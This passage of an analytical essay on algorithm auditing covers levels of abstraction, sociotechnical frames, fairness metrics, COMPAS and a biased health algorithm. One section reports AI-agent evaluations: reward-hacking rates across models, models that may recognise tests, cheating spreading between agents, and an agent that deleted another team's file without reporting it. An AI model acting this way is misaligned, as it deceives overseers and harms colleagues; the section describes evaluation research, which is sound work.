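# Levels of abstraction in algorithm auditing and where harm is located

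## Levels of abstraction and the four frames for describing an algorithmic system

An algorithm audit examines an automated system against stated criteria and reports the findings. Auditors have examined software that screens job applicants, ranks search results and supports medical diagnosis. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) dates the start of the research field to 2014. Laws require some audits, as New York City's does for companies that use AI in employment decisions, and technology companies commission others themselves. Before any audit, someone has to decide what counts as the system. It may be a piece of software, or the software together with the people who act on its outputs. It may also include the organisations that built and bought the software, or the laws and purposes behind it.

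That decision sets a *level of abstraction*, a description that fixes which features of a system an observer records. The level affects which harms an audit can find, who appears responsible for them and which remedies come to mind. Mökander and colleagues distinguish a narrow conception of auditing, in which the auditor feeds a system varied inputs and assesses the outputs, from a broad one, in which the auditor assesses how a company develops software and controls its quality. They prefer the broad conception and define an audit as a systematic and independent process of gathering evidence, evaluating it and reporting the result to those concerned. Such an audit can examine an AI system, an organisation, a process or any mixture of these, so the definition does not settle the level of abstraction.

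### One hiring tool described four ways

The Dutch public employment service, UWV, published a tender for a system that would match jobseekers to vacancies using a standard list of skills called CompetentNL. *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues, 2025) examines 17 documents from the project, six of them about what the system should do. The case is useful here because nobody had built the tool yet, so there is only a description to examine, including what it leaves out.

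As a ranking model, the tool takes in profiles and vacancies and returns a list of matches. An auditor who describes it this way can ask how often the matches are good, and whether they are as good for a 58-year-old as for a 28-year-old. De Troya and colleagues found a promise of better search results in the tender, but no measure of quality, no minimum standard and no requirement to break results down by group.

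The same tool can also be described as an aid to caseworkers. In this frame, the auditor examines how caseworkers use the list and whether they can tell good matches from poor ones. The tender allows caseworkers to send the supplier feedback on search results, but leaves unclear whether they will learn why the tool proposed a match. Without that explanation, they may have little to report, and developers could mistake their silence for satisfaction.

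In the contracted-service frame, a *vendor* supplies the tool and a *deployer*, here UWV, uses it to make decisions about people. The auditor reads contracts, training plans and complaint files. The tender includes no way for jobseekers to complain about the system. De Troya and colleagues concede that UWV may well have a complaints department already, but nothing in the documents prepares its staff for complaints about this tool.

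Finally, the tool is an instrument of employment policy. Its listed functions include profiling, segmentation and "analysis of distance to the labour market". An auditor can ask whether sorting unemployed people in this way is a proper aim for a public service, and which laws constrain it. The tender covers data protection law in some detail but omits non-discrimination law.

All four descriptions are true of the same tool. Auditors will not discover the missing complaints route by testing match quality, however thoroughly, or learn from a careful reading of the contract that older people get worse matches.

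### Hidden detail and dropped detail

To abstract is to describe something by only some of its features. Colburn and Shute (2007), in *Abstraction in Computer Science*, distinguish two ways of doing this. In *information neglect*, which they regard as the mathematician's way, the describer drops a detail because it is irrelevant to the problem. A statement of Pythagoras' theorem can leave out colour, for example, because the theorem holds for right triangles of any colour. In *information hiding*, the programmer's way, the detail stays in the system but sits behind an interface. For example, someone can look up a telephone number in a program by entering a name, without knowing how the program stores its entries.

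An auditor with enough access can recover hidden detail. Mökander and colleagues borrow a scale of such access from earlier research. At the lowest level, the auditor has only public information. In the middle, the auditor can manipulate the model and review its objectives. At the highest level, the auditor sees everything the developer sees, including training data and internal processes. Even then, the auditor cannot recover neglected detail. If the skills list has no entry for being unable to work nights, the vendor's servers will not contain that information, and the auditor has to ask jobseekers. Demands for transparency therefore help much less with neglected detail than with hidden detail.

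Colburn and Shute doubt that software designers can ignore untidy detail as freely as mathematicians do, because people use programs in unpredictable ways and a designer can seldom treat that as irrelevant. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) make a related criticism of research on fair machine learning, which had mostly treated fairness as a property of a black box with inputs and outputs. They argue that fairness is a property of whole systems, such as employment or criminal justice, and that a tool within such a system cannot be fair on its own. They use the term *abstraction error* for a wrong conclusion reached by treating a partial description as complete, and they sort these errors into five traps. De Troya and colleagues use the term *misabstraction* for cases where a representation omits critical context and causes problems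 when it is brought back to the setting where it is used.

### Floridi's method

In *The Method of Levels of Abstraction*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who later co-wrote *Auditing large language models*, adapts a method from computer science that auditors can use to state a level of abstraction. It starts from the *typed variable*, which is a name and the set of values it may take. A typed variable becomes an *observable* once someone states which feature of the system it represents. For example, two researchers may both record a variable *h* that ranges over the rational numbers, one for height in feet and the other for height in metres. They have the same typed variable but different observables. A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables.

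Suppose a level L₀ for the matching tool has two observables:

- *outcome*, with values {shown, not shown}: whether the tool shows a given vacancy to a given jobseeker;
- *vacancy*, with values {open, filled}: whether the job is still available.

The types permit four combinations, but a working tool never shows a filled vacancy. Floridi calls a rule of this sort the *behaviour* of the system at that level. A finer level, L₁, keeps *vacancy* and replaces *outcome* with *score*, a number from 0 to 1, where the tool shows a vacancy if the score is at least 0.7. The relation R between the levels is therefore

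outcome = shown ↔ score ≥ 0.7.

A set of levels with relations like R between them is a *gradient of abstraction*. Floridi requires the fine level in a gradient to rule out whatever the coarse level rules out. If p₀ and p₁ are the behaviours at the two levels, and P_R(p₀) is the coarse behaviour translated through R, the condition is p₁ ⇒ P_R(p₀). So a filled vacancy has to score below 0.7 at L₁. This gradient is *nested*, since every score falls under exactly one outcome and every outcome has scores under it. The finer level gives more detail, since two jobseekers who scored 0.69 and 0.05 for the same job look identical at L₀.

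Levels can also be *disjoint*, with no observable in common. Let L₂ contain only what the caseworker does with a match, with the values {passes it on, withholds it}. An investigator cannot ask at L₀ or L₁ whether caseworkers withhold good matches from older people, and can ask it at L₂ only after adding observables for age and match quality. Floridi counts this among the method's main advantages, because an investigator who states the level settles beforehand which questions make sense and which could in principle be answered.

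A chess example shows how a poorly chosen level of abstraction distorts the evidence. A spectator who can see only which column each piece occupies will miss a rook's moves along its column, and captures will seem to happen at random. That spectator's record and the record of another who sees only the rows can together reconstruct the game, because a row and a column identify a square. Auditors have no similar guarantee that a model test and a contract review will together describe a whole hiring system.

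Floridi holds that people choose a level for a purpose. A taster describes wine by acidity and colour, a buyer by vintage and price, and a cellar-keeper by serving temperature and the number of bottles left. It would be odd to ask which description is the true one. Floridi says one can still rank levels by how well they cohere with each other, how fully they use the same data, and how well they meet the demands of explanation and prediction. A vendor therefore cannot justify a boundary just by declaring one within which nothing goes wrong. If the purpose is to explain why older people get fewer interviews, a level with no observable for age is a bad one, even if the vendor declares it openly.

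The computer scientist Jan van Leeuwen has objected that the definition needs a supplement, because a set of observables does not specify the perspective from which to read it. He would attach annotations to each level, outside the formal definition, to supply that perspective and clarify how levels relate. In the hiring tool, for example, the vendor may take the value "shown" to mean that a score passed a cut-off, while a caseworker may take the same value to mean that the person suits the job. Floridi's observables already include a statement of what they represent, and Floridi grants that this interpretation stays informal, so the two positions are fairly close. An audit report that other people will rely on should probably err on the side of writing down too much of this interpretation.

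### The four frames

A *frame* is a level of abstraction that sets the boundary of a design or an audit. De Troya and colleagues define four frames, which the four descriptions of the matching tool follow.

The *algorithmic frame* contains the technical parts: the model, its input data, the labels it learns to predict, its outputs, and the software and hardware around it. It also includes performance measures and fairness criteria.

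The *operational frame* covers the system in use, including the people who act on its outputs and can correct them. De Troya and colleagues take its structure from safety engineering, in which a *controller* keeps a *controlled process* within safe limits. In hiring, the tool is the controlled process and the caseworker is the controller. Information about the state of the tool reaches the caseworker through a reference channel, and the caseworker's corrections go back through a control channel. Both channels have to work, because a caseworker who has the authority to reject a match but doesn't know why the tool proposed it has little basis for correcting it.

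The *organisational frame* surrounds this and covers management, design work, staffing, contracts and complaint procedures. It can include several organisations, so UWV, its supplier and the agreement between them all fall inside it. The *institutional frame* consists of formal rules, such as laws, standards and rights, and informal ones, such as codes of conduct and unwritten norms. Informal practice can weaken a formal rule, for instance when an official uses discretion to ignore a norm and waits to see whether anyone enforces it.

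The four frames together form the *sociotechnical stack*, the layers of a single *sociotechnical system*, whose results depend on technical and social parts working together. The stack is easy to take too literally. Floridi defends levels only as ways of observing, and thinks it probably untenable that reality itself comes in levels. De Troya and colleagues, however, present their frames as an ontology, an account of what the system consists of. This difference matters mainly when someone asks which frame a fault is "in". De Troya and colleagues put the missing quality measure in the algorithmic frame because evaluation belongs there. That label identifies what is missing but not who left it out. Whoever did so was drafting a procurement document, which is organisational work.

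### Other divisions in use

Several schemes divide algorithmic systems into different frames, sometimes under the same names. Selbst and colleagues define the algorithmic frame very narrowly. Within it, one can ask only how well a model captures the relation between the data representations and the labels, and they argue that fairness cannot be defined there. Their *data frame* also covers the inputs and outputs, so a researcher can question the choice of labels or add demographic information. Their *sociotechnical frame* adds human decisions and institutions. De Troya and colleagues include data, labels and fairness criteria in their algorithmic frame, which therefore covers both the algorithmic and data frames of Selbst and colleagues, and they split the sociotechnical frame into three. The claim that "the algorithmic frame cannot express fairness" is therefore plausible under the older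 definition but false under the newer one. The rest of this report uses the newer, wider definition.

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, sort evaluations into three layers by what they target. For false information from a chatbot, a *capability* evaluation measures how often the system makes factual errors. A *human interaction* evaluation examines whether people believe the errors, which depends on who is using the system and how the application presents its output. A *systemic impact* evaluation looks for wider effects, such as on public trust in shared media. The layers have no sharp boundaries, and evaluators can work on all three at once. Weidinger and colleagues also collected the evaluations they knew of up to October 2023, and most were at the capability layer. The scheme was still in use in 2025, when *From Noise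 to Signal to Selbstzweck*, a paper on variation in the labels that human annotators assign to text, set out the same three layers.

Mökander and colleagues base their framework on the supply chain of large language models, which one company typically trains and many others adapt. They propose *governance audits* of the companies that design and distribute the models, *model audits* after initial training and before release, and *application audits* of the products that other developers build with the models. Findings from each kind of audit inform the others.

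| Scheme | Parts | What it sorts | Where an employment service that buys a tool appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Troya and colleagues | Algorithmic, operational, organisational, institutional | Components and conditions of a system | In the organisational frame |
| Selbst and colleagues | Algorithmic, data, sociotechnical | What a designer takes into account | In the sociotechnical frame, along with users and law |
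| Weidinger and colleagues | Capability, human interaction, systemic impact | Targets of a safety evaluation | In systemic impact, as something the tool affects |
| Mökander and colleagues | Model, application, governance | Targets of an audit | Outside governance audits, which examine the model's provider |

The last column matters most for the question of harm. The institutional frame covers the conditions that shape a system, while the systemic impact layer covers the system's consequences, even though each is the widest part of its scheme and concerns society at large. Two auditors who each claim to have taken the widest possible view could therefore have examined different things.

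### Harm, hazard, wrong and friction

Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024), in *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*, complain that most writing on algorithmic harm never defines the word. They start from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg's distinction between a *harm*, which is a setback to someone's interests, and a *wrong*, which is unjust treatment. The two often coincide, but either can occur without the other. If a company has to cut staff and its software justifiably selects a certain employee, that employee is harmed by losing a livelihood but is not wronged. Conversely, suppose Company A's algorithm rejects a jobseeker for belonging to a protected group, and the jobseeker happily accepts an offer from Company B, having disliked Company A all along. Company A has wronged the jobseeker without setting back any interest that the jobseeker recognises.

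Diberardino and colleagues admit that Feinberg's definition has known weaknesses. If harm means being worse off than one would otherwise have been, an injury that happens to prevent a greater injury does not count as harm. People also differ over what their interests are. The distinction is still worth keeping because it affects which level an auditor needs. An auditor who looks only for people left worse off will miss Company A. Even after finding a setback, the auditor has to learn how it came about before calling it a wrong, which usually means widening the frame. Diberardino and colleagues give the example of a cook who cuts a finger, which looks like just an accident until one learns that the kitchen was an unsafe workplace.

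A *hazard* is a condition that can lead to harm but has not yet done so. De Troya and colleagues class the missing quality measure in the UWV tender as a hazard, and everything they found in the tender came before any harm because there was no tool to cause it. By *friction* they mean difficulty in making a system work in its setting, such as the caseworker's trouble in giving useful feedback or the jobseeker's in lodging a complaint. Friction does not necessarily set back anyone's interests or treat anyone unjustly, but it can hide a hazard until harm follows. Mökander and colleagues separate compliance audits, which compare a system with existing rules, from risk audits, which ask open-ended questions about how it works. A compliance audit suits wrongs that a law already describes, while a risk audit is more likely to reveal hazards and frictions.

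### Caused, felt, detectable, correctable

"Where is the harm?" can mean where it is caused, where people feel it, where someone could detect it, or where someone could correct it. De Troya and colleagues show how harm can be caused in one place and felt in another. In three of their four examples, an omission in some frame becomes a problem for a jobseeker in the operational frame, at the caseworker's desk. The places where someone could detect or correct the harm can be different again.

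Suppose a supplier builds the matching tool exactly as the tender specifies and trains it on records of past hiring, from which it learns to show older jobseekers fewer suitable vacancies. On one reasonable account, the cause lies in the organisational frame, where UWV's staff wrote a specification with no test that would have caught the problem. An older jobseeker feels the harm in the operational frame, as a short and discouraging list. Neither the jobseeker nor the caseworker can easily detect it there, because each sees too few lists to notice a pattern. Detecting it requires comparing thousands of lists by age, in the algorithmic frame. The supplier has delivered what the contract required, so it may refuse to correct the tool without further payment. If UWV will not pay, the jobseeker's remaining option is non-discrimination law, in the institutional frame.

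Which frame the correction belongs to depends on the details of the example. If a better contract had let UWV require the supplier to retrain the model, the correction would have belonged to the organisational frame. The cause is even harder to place in a single frame. If the hiring records had contained no bias against older people, the tool would not have learned one. If the tender had demanded results by age group, UWV would probably have caught the problem before launch, and the drafters would have been much less likely to omit that demand if a law had required such a test in every public tender. Each of these changes, in a different frame, might have prevented the same harm, so singling out one cause takes a further argument about who had a duty to act or whose action would have prevented the harm most reliably.

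## The case for locating harm in the algorithm

One argument for singling out the algorithm is practical. An auditor can run it a thousand times on the same case, run a rival product on that case too, and have someone else repeat the test. If the results are bad, the developer can change the software and the auditor can test it again. None of this works well on a caseworker, a management team or a law. Someone can accept this argument without believing that injustice begins in the software.

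### Testing people and testing software

In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004) tested human recruiters by answering more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. They randomly gave each résumé a name common among either white or Black Americans. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. Each employer saw only about four of the résumés, so the experiment showed discrimination across a job market but could not prove it against any one firm. Quillian, Pager and colleagues (2017) pooled American experiments of this kind going back to 1989 and found no decline in discrimination against Black applicants.

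Mullainathan then wrote *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms* (2019) with the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg, the economist Jens Ludwig and the lawyer Cass Sunstein. They argue that software can make discrimination much easier to prove. When a firm hires fewer women than men, a court has to decide whether discrimination explains the gap. If people made the decisions, the court depends largely on their accounts of their own reasons, which may be dishonest or sincerely mistaken.

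A hiring algorithm leaves better evidence of discrimination than a human recruiter does, because an investigator can rerun its decisions with one thing changed. Kleinberg and colleagues separate the *screener*, which scores applicants, from the *trainer*, the procedure that builds the screener from past data. The people who set up the trainer must specify the outcome to predict, the facts about applicants it may use and the examples it learns from. An investigator with access to all three can change one, rebuild the screener and see how much of the gap between groups disappears. The investigator can also resubmit an application with only the applicant's sex changed. Any gap that remains after these checks probably reflects differences in the applicants' circumstances before they applied.

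*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* argues that proof of discrimination will be easier with algorithms, "or at least it should be, and can be made to be". This requires firms to keep the training data and the records of design choices, and investigators to be able to get them. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) makes a seemingly contrary point, that opaque algorithmic decisions make it hard for people to assess whether they have suffered discrimination. The two claims can both be true, because an investigator with the records sees thousands of decisions and a rejected applicant sees only one. The argument of Kleinberg and colleagues is therefore partly an argument for laws on access, and it is much weaker where a vendor can refuse to provide the records.

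### How an input-output audit works

Outsiders can learn a lot about a system without the vendor's records by feeding it inputs and collecting the outputs. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) reviews 62 audits of public-facing systems, most of them looking for discrimination or for distortion, such as search results that favour some news outlets. Some researchers query a system directly, while others write programs that pose as users (a *sock puppet* audit) or pay real users to try it. Researchers can also read the code, though Bandy found this method underused. The review counted a study as an audit only if it tested the algorithm itself, so it left out nine studies of how people experience algorithms and five of how developers built them.

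Once auditors have the outputs, they calculate rates for each group. Five measures cover most of the disputes about fairness:

- The *selection rate* is the share of a group that the tool selects.
- The *disparate impact ratio* is one group's selection rate divided by the reference group's.
- The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share the tool flags among people who do have the outcome it predicts.
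- The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share it flags among people who do not have that outcome.
- The *positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share who have the outcome among the people it flags.

In the résumé experiment, the disparate impact ratio was 6.45/9.65, or 0.67. American federal guidelines of 1978 treat a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of possible discrimination in hiring, and New York City's bias audit law requires a similar calculation. An auditor needs only the outputs and each person's group to calculate the ratio. The other three measures also require the truth about each person, which may be unavailable. For example, an employer never learns how well the rejected applicants would have done the job.

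A low ratio does not prove discrimination if the groups differ in their qualifications. Random assignment ruled out such differences in the résumé experiment, but real applicants may well differ. Analysts often respond by comparing applicants who match on every recorded characteristic, which can hide discrimination. Suppose an employer favours people who played lacrosse at school, most of them white, though lacrosse has nothing to do with the job. If the analyst compares lacrosse players only with other lacrosse players, the racial gap disappears. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem, known as *included-variable bias*, with a method called *risk-adjusted regression*. The analyst uses all the available information to estimate how qualified each person is, then compares decisions across groups among people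 with similar estimates. The method works for human decisions as well as algorithmic ones, but its results depend on how well qualification is measured.

Repeated tests can show whether an algorithm has improved, as they did for face-analysis software. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested how accurately products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ identified the sex of 1,270 members of parliament from photographs. Error rates were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men but as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test after the three companies had released new versions. Errors for darker-skinned women had fallen from 34.7% to 17.0% at IBM, from 20.8% to 1.5% at Microsoft and from 34.5% to 4.1% at Face++. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for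 the same group. The companies knew about the benchmark by then, so some of the improvement may not carry over to other photographs. Still, the new versions came in under a year, and employers would probably find it harder to reduce bias among their recruiters as much in that time.

### A health algorithm with the wrong target

Obermeyer, Powers, Mullainathan and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, audited software that American health systems use to find patients who need extra help with complex illnesses. At the hospital they studied, the software automatically put forward patients whose risk scores were at or above the 97th percentile, and prompted doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th. It calculated the scores from a year of insurance records, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and past costs, but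 not race.

The vendor had trained the software to predict how much a patient's care would cost in the following year. Cost was a *proxy* for health need, a stand-in that is easier to measure. This seemed sensible, since caring for sick people generally costs more.

The team had data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. Unlike most outside auditors, they had the inputs, the scores and the patients' later health records. They first checked whether Black and white patients with the same score were equally healthy. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26% more than the 3.8 among white patients. The team then simulated a fairer list by replacing the healthiest white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until no such swaps were left. The Black share of patients above the cut-off rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

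Next they compared the scores with cost, the outcome the software was supposed to predict, and found that Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. The two results are consistent because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients received less care, partly because they had worse access to it, so their costs understated their needs.

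To isolate the effect of the label, the team trained new models on the same inputs with different targets. When the target was total cost, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group. When it was the number of active chronic conditions, they made up 26.7%. (The 46.5% in the simulation is not a fair target for these models, because the simulation used the patients' actual health, which a model has to predict.)

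The vendor then repeated the main analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The vendor and the team built a version that predicted both health and cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

This is probably the best evidence for auditing the artefact, because changing the label removed most of the measured disparity without retraining doctors or passing a law. The 84% reduction was measured in database scores, though, and no one had yet shown that patients were healthier as a result. The audit also succeeded because the team looked beyond the vendor's own measure of success. An auditor who had checked only whether the software predicted cost equally well for both groups would have passed it.

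### Can the algorithm itself be biased?

The cost records in the health study were accurate, which counts against the common view that algorithms are biased only when their data are. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, defended that view on Twitter in 2020 after a tool for sharpening blurred photographs turned a recognisable image of Barack Obama into one of a white man. LeCun blamed the training photographs, most of which were of white people. The philosophical paper *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2022) argues that bias can also enter when people design an algorithm and build a model with it.

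Some of the disagreement is about what "algorithm" means. It sounds absurd to call pure mathematics biased, but nobody seriously doubts that an entire automated decision system in its social setting can be. Stinson takes a middle sense, a set of rules for a specific task, so the same rules can be harmless for one task and discriminatory for another. For example, alphabetical order is a fair way to split up the queue at a conference desk. In 2020, Toronto-area school boards used it to assign online pupils to classes and then did not hire enough teachers in time. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for lessons. The boards had the correct names, so better data would not have helped.

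Stinson also separates the location of bias from responsibility for it. We can know that a data set is skewed without knowing whether the people who collected it were careless, and programmers with good intentions can build a biased model. Stinson lists five stages at which bias can enter: problem selection, data collection, algorithm design, model building and use. "The algorithm itself" most plausibly lies in the third and fourth.

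YouTube's recommendation system is Stinson's example of biased design. Its developers optimised it for watch time and clicks rather than for user satisfaction or reliable sources, which put advertising revenue ahead of what users and society might want. Stinson's example of bias in model building is the algorithm that replaced British school-leaving exams in 2020. It adjusted teachers' grades to match each school's past results so closely that if no one at a school had ever earned the top grade, no one there could get it that year. Stinson thinks the exam records were adequate and using a school's history was reasonable, but the model was at fault for tying individual pupils too tightly to that history. Four days after the results came out, the government dropped the algorithm and went back to the teachers' grades.

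A purer example comes from *k-means*, a standard method for sorting data points into a chosen number of clusters. It places the cluster centres to minimise the sum of squared distances from each point to its nearest centre. Stinson describes a data set with a large, spread-out group and a small group some way off, where k-means puts both centres in the large group. To see why, suppose a health service wants to site two clinics along a road. There are 50 people in a village at kilometre 0, another 50 in a village at kilometre 10 and four people in a hamlet at kilometre 20. K-means puts one clinic in the first village and the other at kilometre 10.7, more than 9 kilometres from the hamlet. If the service instead minimises the average squared distance for whichever group is worse off, villagers or hamlet-dwellers, the second clinic moves to about kilometre 15.9. It is then 4.1 kilometres from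 the hamlet and 5.9 from the second village. Both plans use the same complete and correct data, so the difference between them comes from the objective.

Stinson's distinction is a fairly good answer to the objection that the bias is really in the person who chose the objective. That person may be responsible, but an auditor will still find the fault in the algorithm, and a developer can remove it there. The Toronto example is harder for anyone who wants to audit the artefact alone. Alphabetical order did damage there only because teachers arrived late, and no test of the sorting rule would have revealed that. An auditor who accepts Stinson's middle sense of "algorithm" has to know what the task is and how it is going.

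### COMPAS and the limit of metrics

Sometimes auditors have good data, know the task and still cannot agree on whether a tool is fair. COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. For *Machine Bias*, an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. Of those who did not, 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. The vendor, Northpointe, replied that a medium or high score meant about the same for both groups, since 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants who received one reoffended.

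ProPublica was comparing false positive rates and Northpointe positive predictive values. Both had their sums right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two measures are tied together by the *base rate*, the share *p* of a group that reoffends. The derivation is short. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly flags

TP = TPR × pN

of them. PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend, TP/(TP + FP), so the number of people the tool flags wrongly is

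FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV.

The false positive rate is FP divided by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend. Substituting gives

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR.

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.7 and a TPR of 0.7 in each of two groups, so its warnings are equally reliable in both and it finds the same share of reoffenders. The last two factors multiply to 0.3, leaving FPR = 0.3 × p/(1 − p). If half of group A and 30% of group B reoffend, the numbers are as follows.

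| Per 1,000 people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders the tool flags | 350 | 210 |
| Other people the tool flags | 150 | 90 |
| False positive rate | 150/500 = 30% | 90/700 ≈ 13% |

A member of group A who would not reoffend is more than twice as likely to get a false warning as one in group B. The developer can close this gap only by giving up something else. Lowering group A's false positive rate to group B's while keeping PPV at 0.7 would mean cutting TPR in group A from 0.7 to 0.3, so the tool would miss 70% of the reoffenders there. Raising group B's rate to group A's 30% at the same PPV is impossible, because it would take a TPR of 1.63 and the maximum is 1. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the warnings are never wrong.

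The Broward County figures fit the formula. About 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants faced new charges, and this difference in base rates alone would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. COMPAS also flagged 72% of the Black reoffenders and 52% of the white ones, which multiplies that ratio by a further 1.4. The slightly higher PPV for Black defendants narrows the gap a little, to the roughly twofold difference that ProPublica reported.

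Writers often skip over the choice of measure. *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States*, for instance, refers to the finding that COMPAS gave "biased predictions against African-American defendants". The predictions were biased when judged by false positive rates, but not when judged by positive predictive value. Choosing between these measures means deciding how bad it is to detain someone who would not have committed a crime and how bad it is to release someone who goes on to commit one. That is a moral and political judgement, even if we set aside whether courts should use such scores.

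Even an agreed measure may not settle whether a disparity is wrong. *How I Would have been Differently Treated*, a philosophical paper on discrimination, considers an imaginary risk tool with unequal false positive rates for Black and white people. In one version, racist policing distorted the data because officers entered majority-Black schools but never majority-white ones. In the other, the same pattern arose from bad luck in who was arrested. The paper treats only the first as potentially wrongful discrimination. An auditor who saw only the tool's inputs and outputs would record the same numbers for both.

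### Same scenarios, different models

Auditors of AI agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, make a newer version of the case for locating harm in the artefact. They swap one model for another while keeping the scenarios fixed. If the instructions, tools and scoring also stay the same, a large enough difference in behaviour must come from the model.

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which applies 17 such tests to new models. One measures *reward hacking*, in which an agent cheats to get credit for a task it has not properly done. Gray Swan put 20 models through 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each one cheated. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the worst result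 was 62.8%, for Google's older Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Because the work was held constant, such a wide spread is strong evidence that models differ. Models can also improve from one version to the next. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 14.1%, and its successor, Opus 5.5, scored 4.1%. The uncertainty range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so the improvement is probably real, but small differences between neighbours in the ranking mean little. The ranking also depends on the hazard. Google's newest models were among the best on a test of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads.

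Outsiders can only partly check these results. Gray Swan publishes its data but keeps the scenarios private so that developers cannot train on them. This also prevents other researchers from rerunning the test. The company pays for the public tests itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy, and sells private tests to developers.

A cheating rate measures a model on a particular set of tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared 13 models and found that some with rates near zero on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. Simple changes to the test environment that closed off the shortcuts cut cheating from about 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the success rate. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) describes tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which all five models cheated on cybersecurity tasks. Gray Swan's 0.8%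 is therefore good evidence of how GPT-6.2 Astra compares with its rivals, but much weaker evidence of how often it will cheat at a particular company.

Scoring can also go wrong, because evaluators usually rely on human inspection or another AI model to spot cheating, and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that both can be unreliable. Efroni plants loopholes in the tasks so that a program can tell for certain when an agent uses one. Planted loopholes will not help if a model behaves well only when tested. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that it is hard to tell whether developers' training has just taught models to game the benchmarks for good behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a related limitation, that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. This weakness is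 specific to the newest systems, since the Toronto school boards' sorting rule could not have behaved differently for an inspector.

Tests of one agent at a time also miss the influence of other agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments on more than 20,000 agents built on six models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% did when the shared record showed that the cheat had been accepted.

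These tests mostly measure hazard. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished the task without reporting the deletion. In a real office, the damage would depend on whether anyone had kept a copy, whether the agent needed permission to delete other people's files and how soon a colleague noticed.

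## The case for locating harm in how people use the system

In August 2018, a judge in Fayette County, Kentucky, set bail at $7,500 for a man facing drug, gun and traffic charges. He could not pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. McKay (2025) tells his story in *Who decides?*, an article about the risk ratings that Kentucky's judges receive. Software can rate a defendant as high risk, but a judge decides whether to demand money, and the judge also has the charges to consider and a reputation to protect. Those who locate harm in use argue that auditors should examine the decision, because people suffer from decisions and a model's output is only one input to a decision.

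The argument is weakest where no one reviews the output before it affects a person. The health software that Obermeyer's team audited automatically put forward the highest-scoring patients, so for them the score was nearly the same as the decision. The argument is stronger for patients in the next band down, where a doctor had to choose.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in criminal courts, separates three questions: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than a judge, and whether judges decide better when they have it. A good answer to one does not guarantee a good answer to the next, since even an accurate tool has little effect if judges ignore it.

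### The controller and its two channels

In the controller model behind the operational frame, a tool's user learns about its state through the reference channel and corrects it through the control channel. De Troya and colleagues argue that harm happens in use, so an auditor who stays within the algorithmic frame cannot fully understand it.

The model is useful mainly because auditors can use it to decide where to look. In Kentucky between 2011 and 2013, the risk software gave each defendant a score from 0 to 24, but judges learned only whether the defendant was low, moderate or high risk. Defendants with 6 and 13 points were both rated "moderate", so the reference channel omitted a difference that might have mattered. The control channel was narrow too. A judge could depart from a rating in one case but could not change the scoring rule, so the next similar defendant would get the same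 rating.

Judges can also discover their mistakes only after lenient decisions, as McKay explains. A judge can find out that someone they released missed a court date, but nobody can find out whether someone they jailed would have turned up. A controller who hears about only one kind of error has a reason to commit more of the other kind, however good the software is.

### A fairness guarantee and a selective judge

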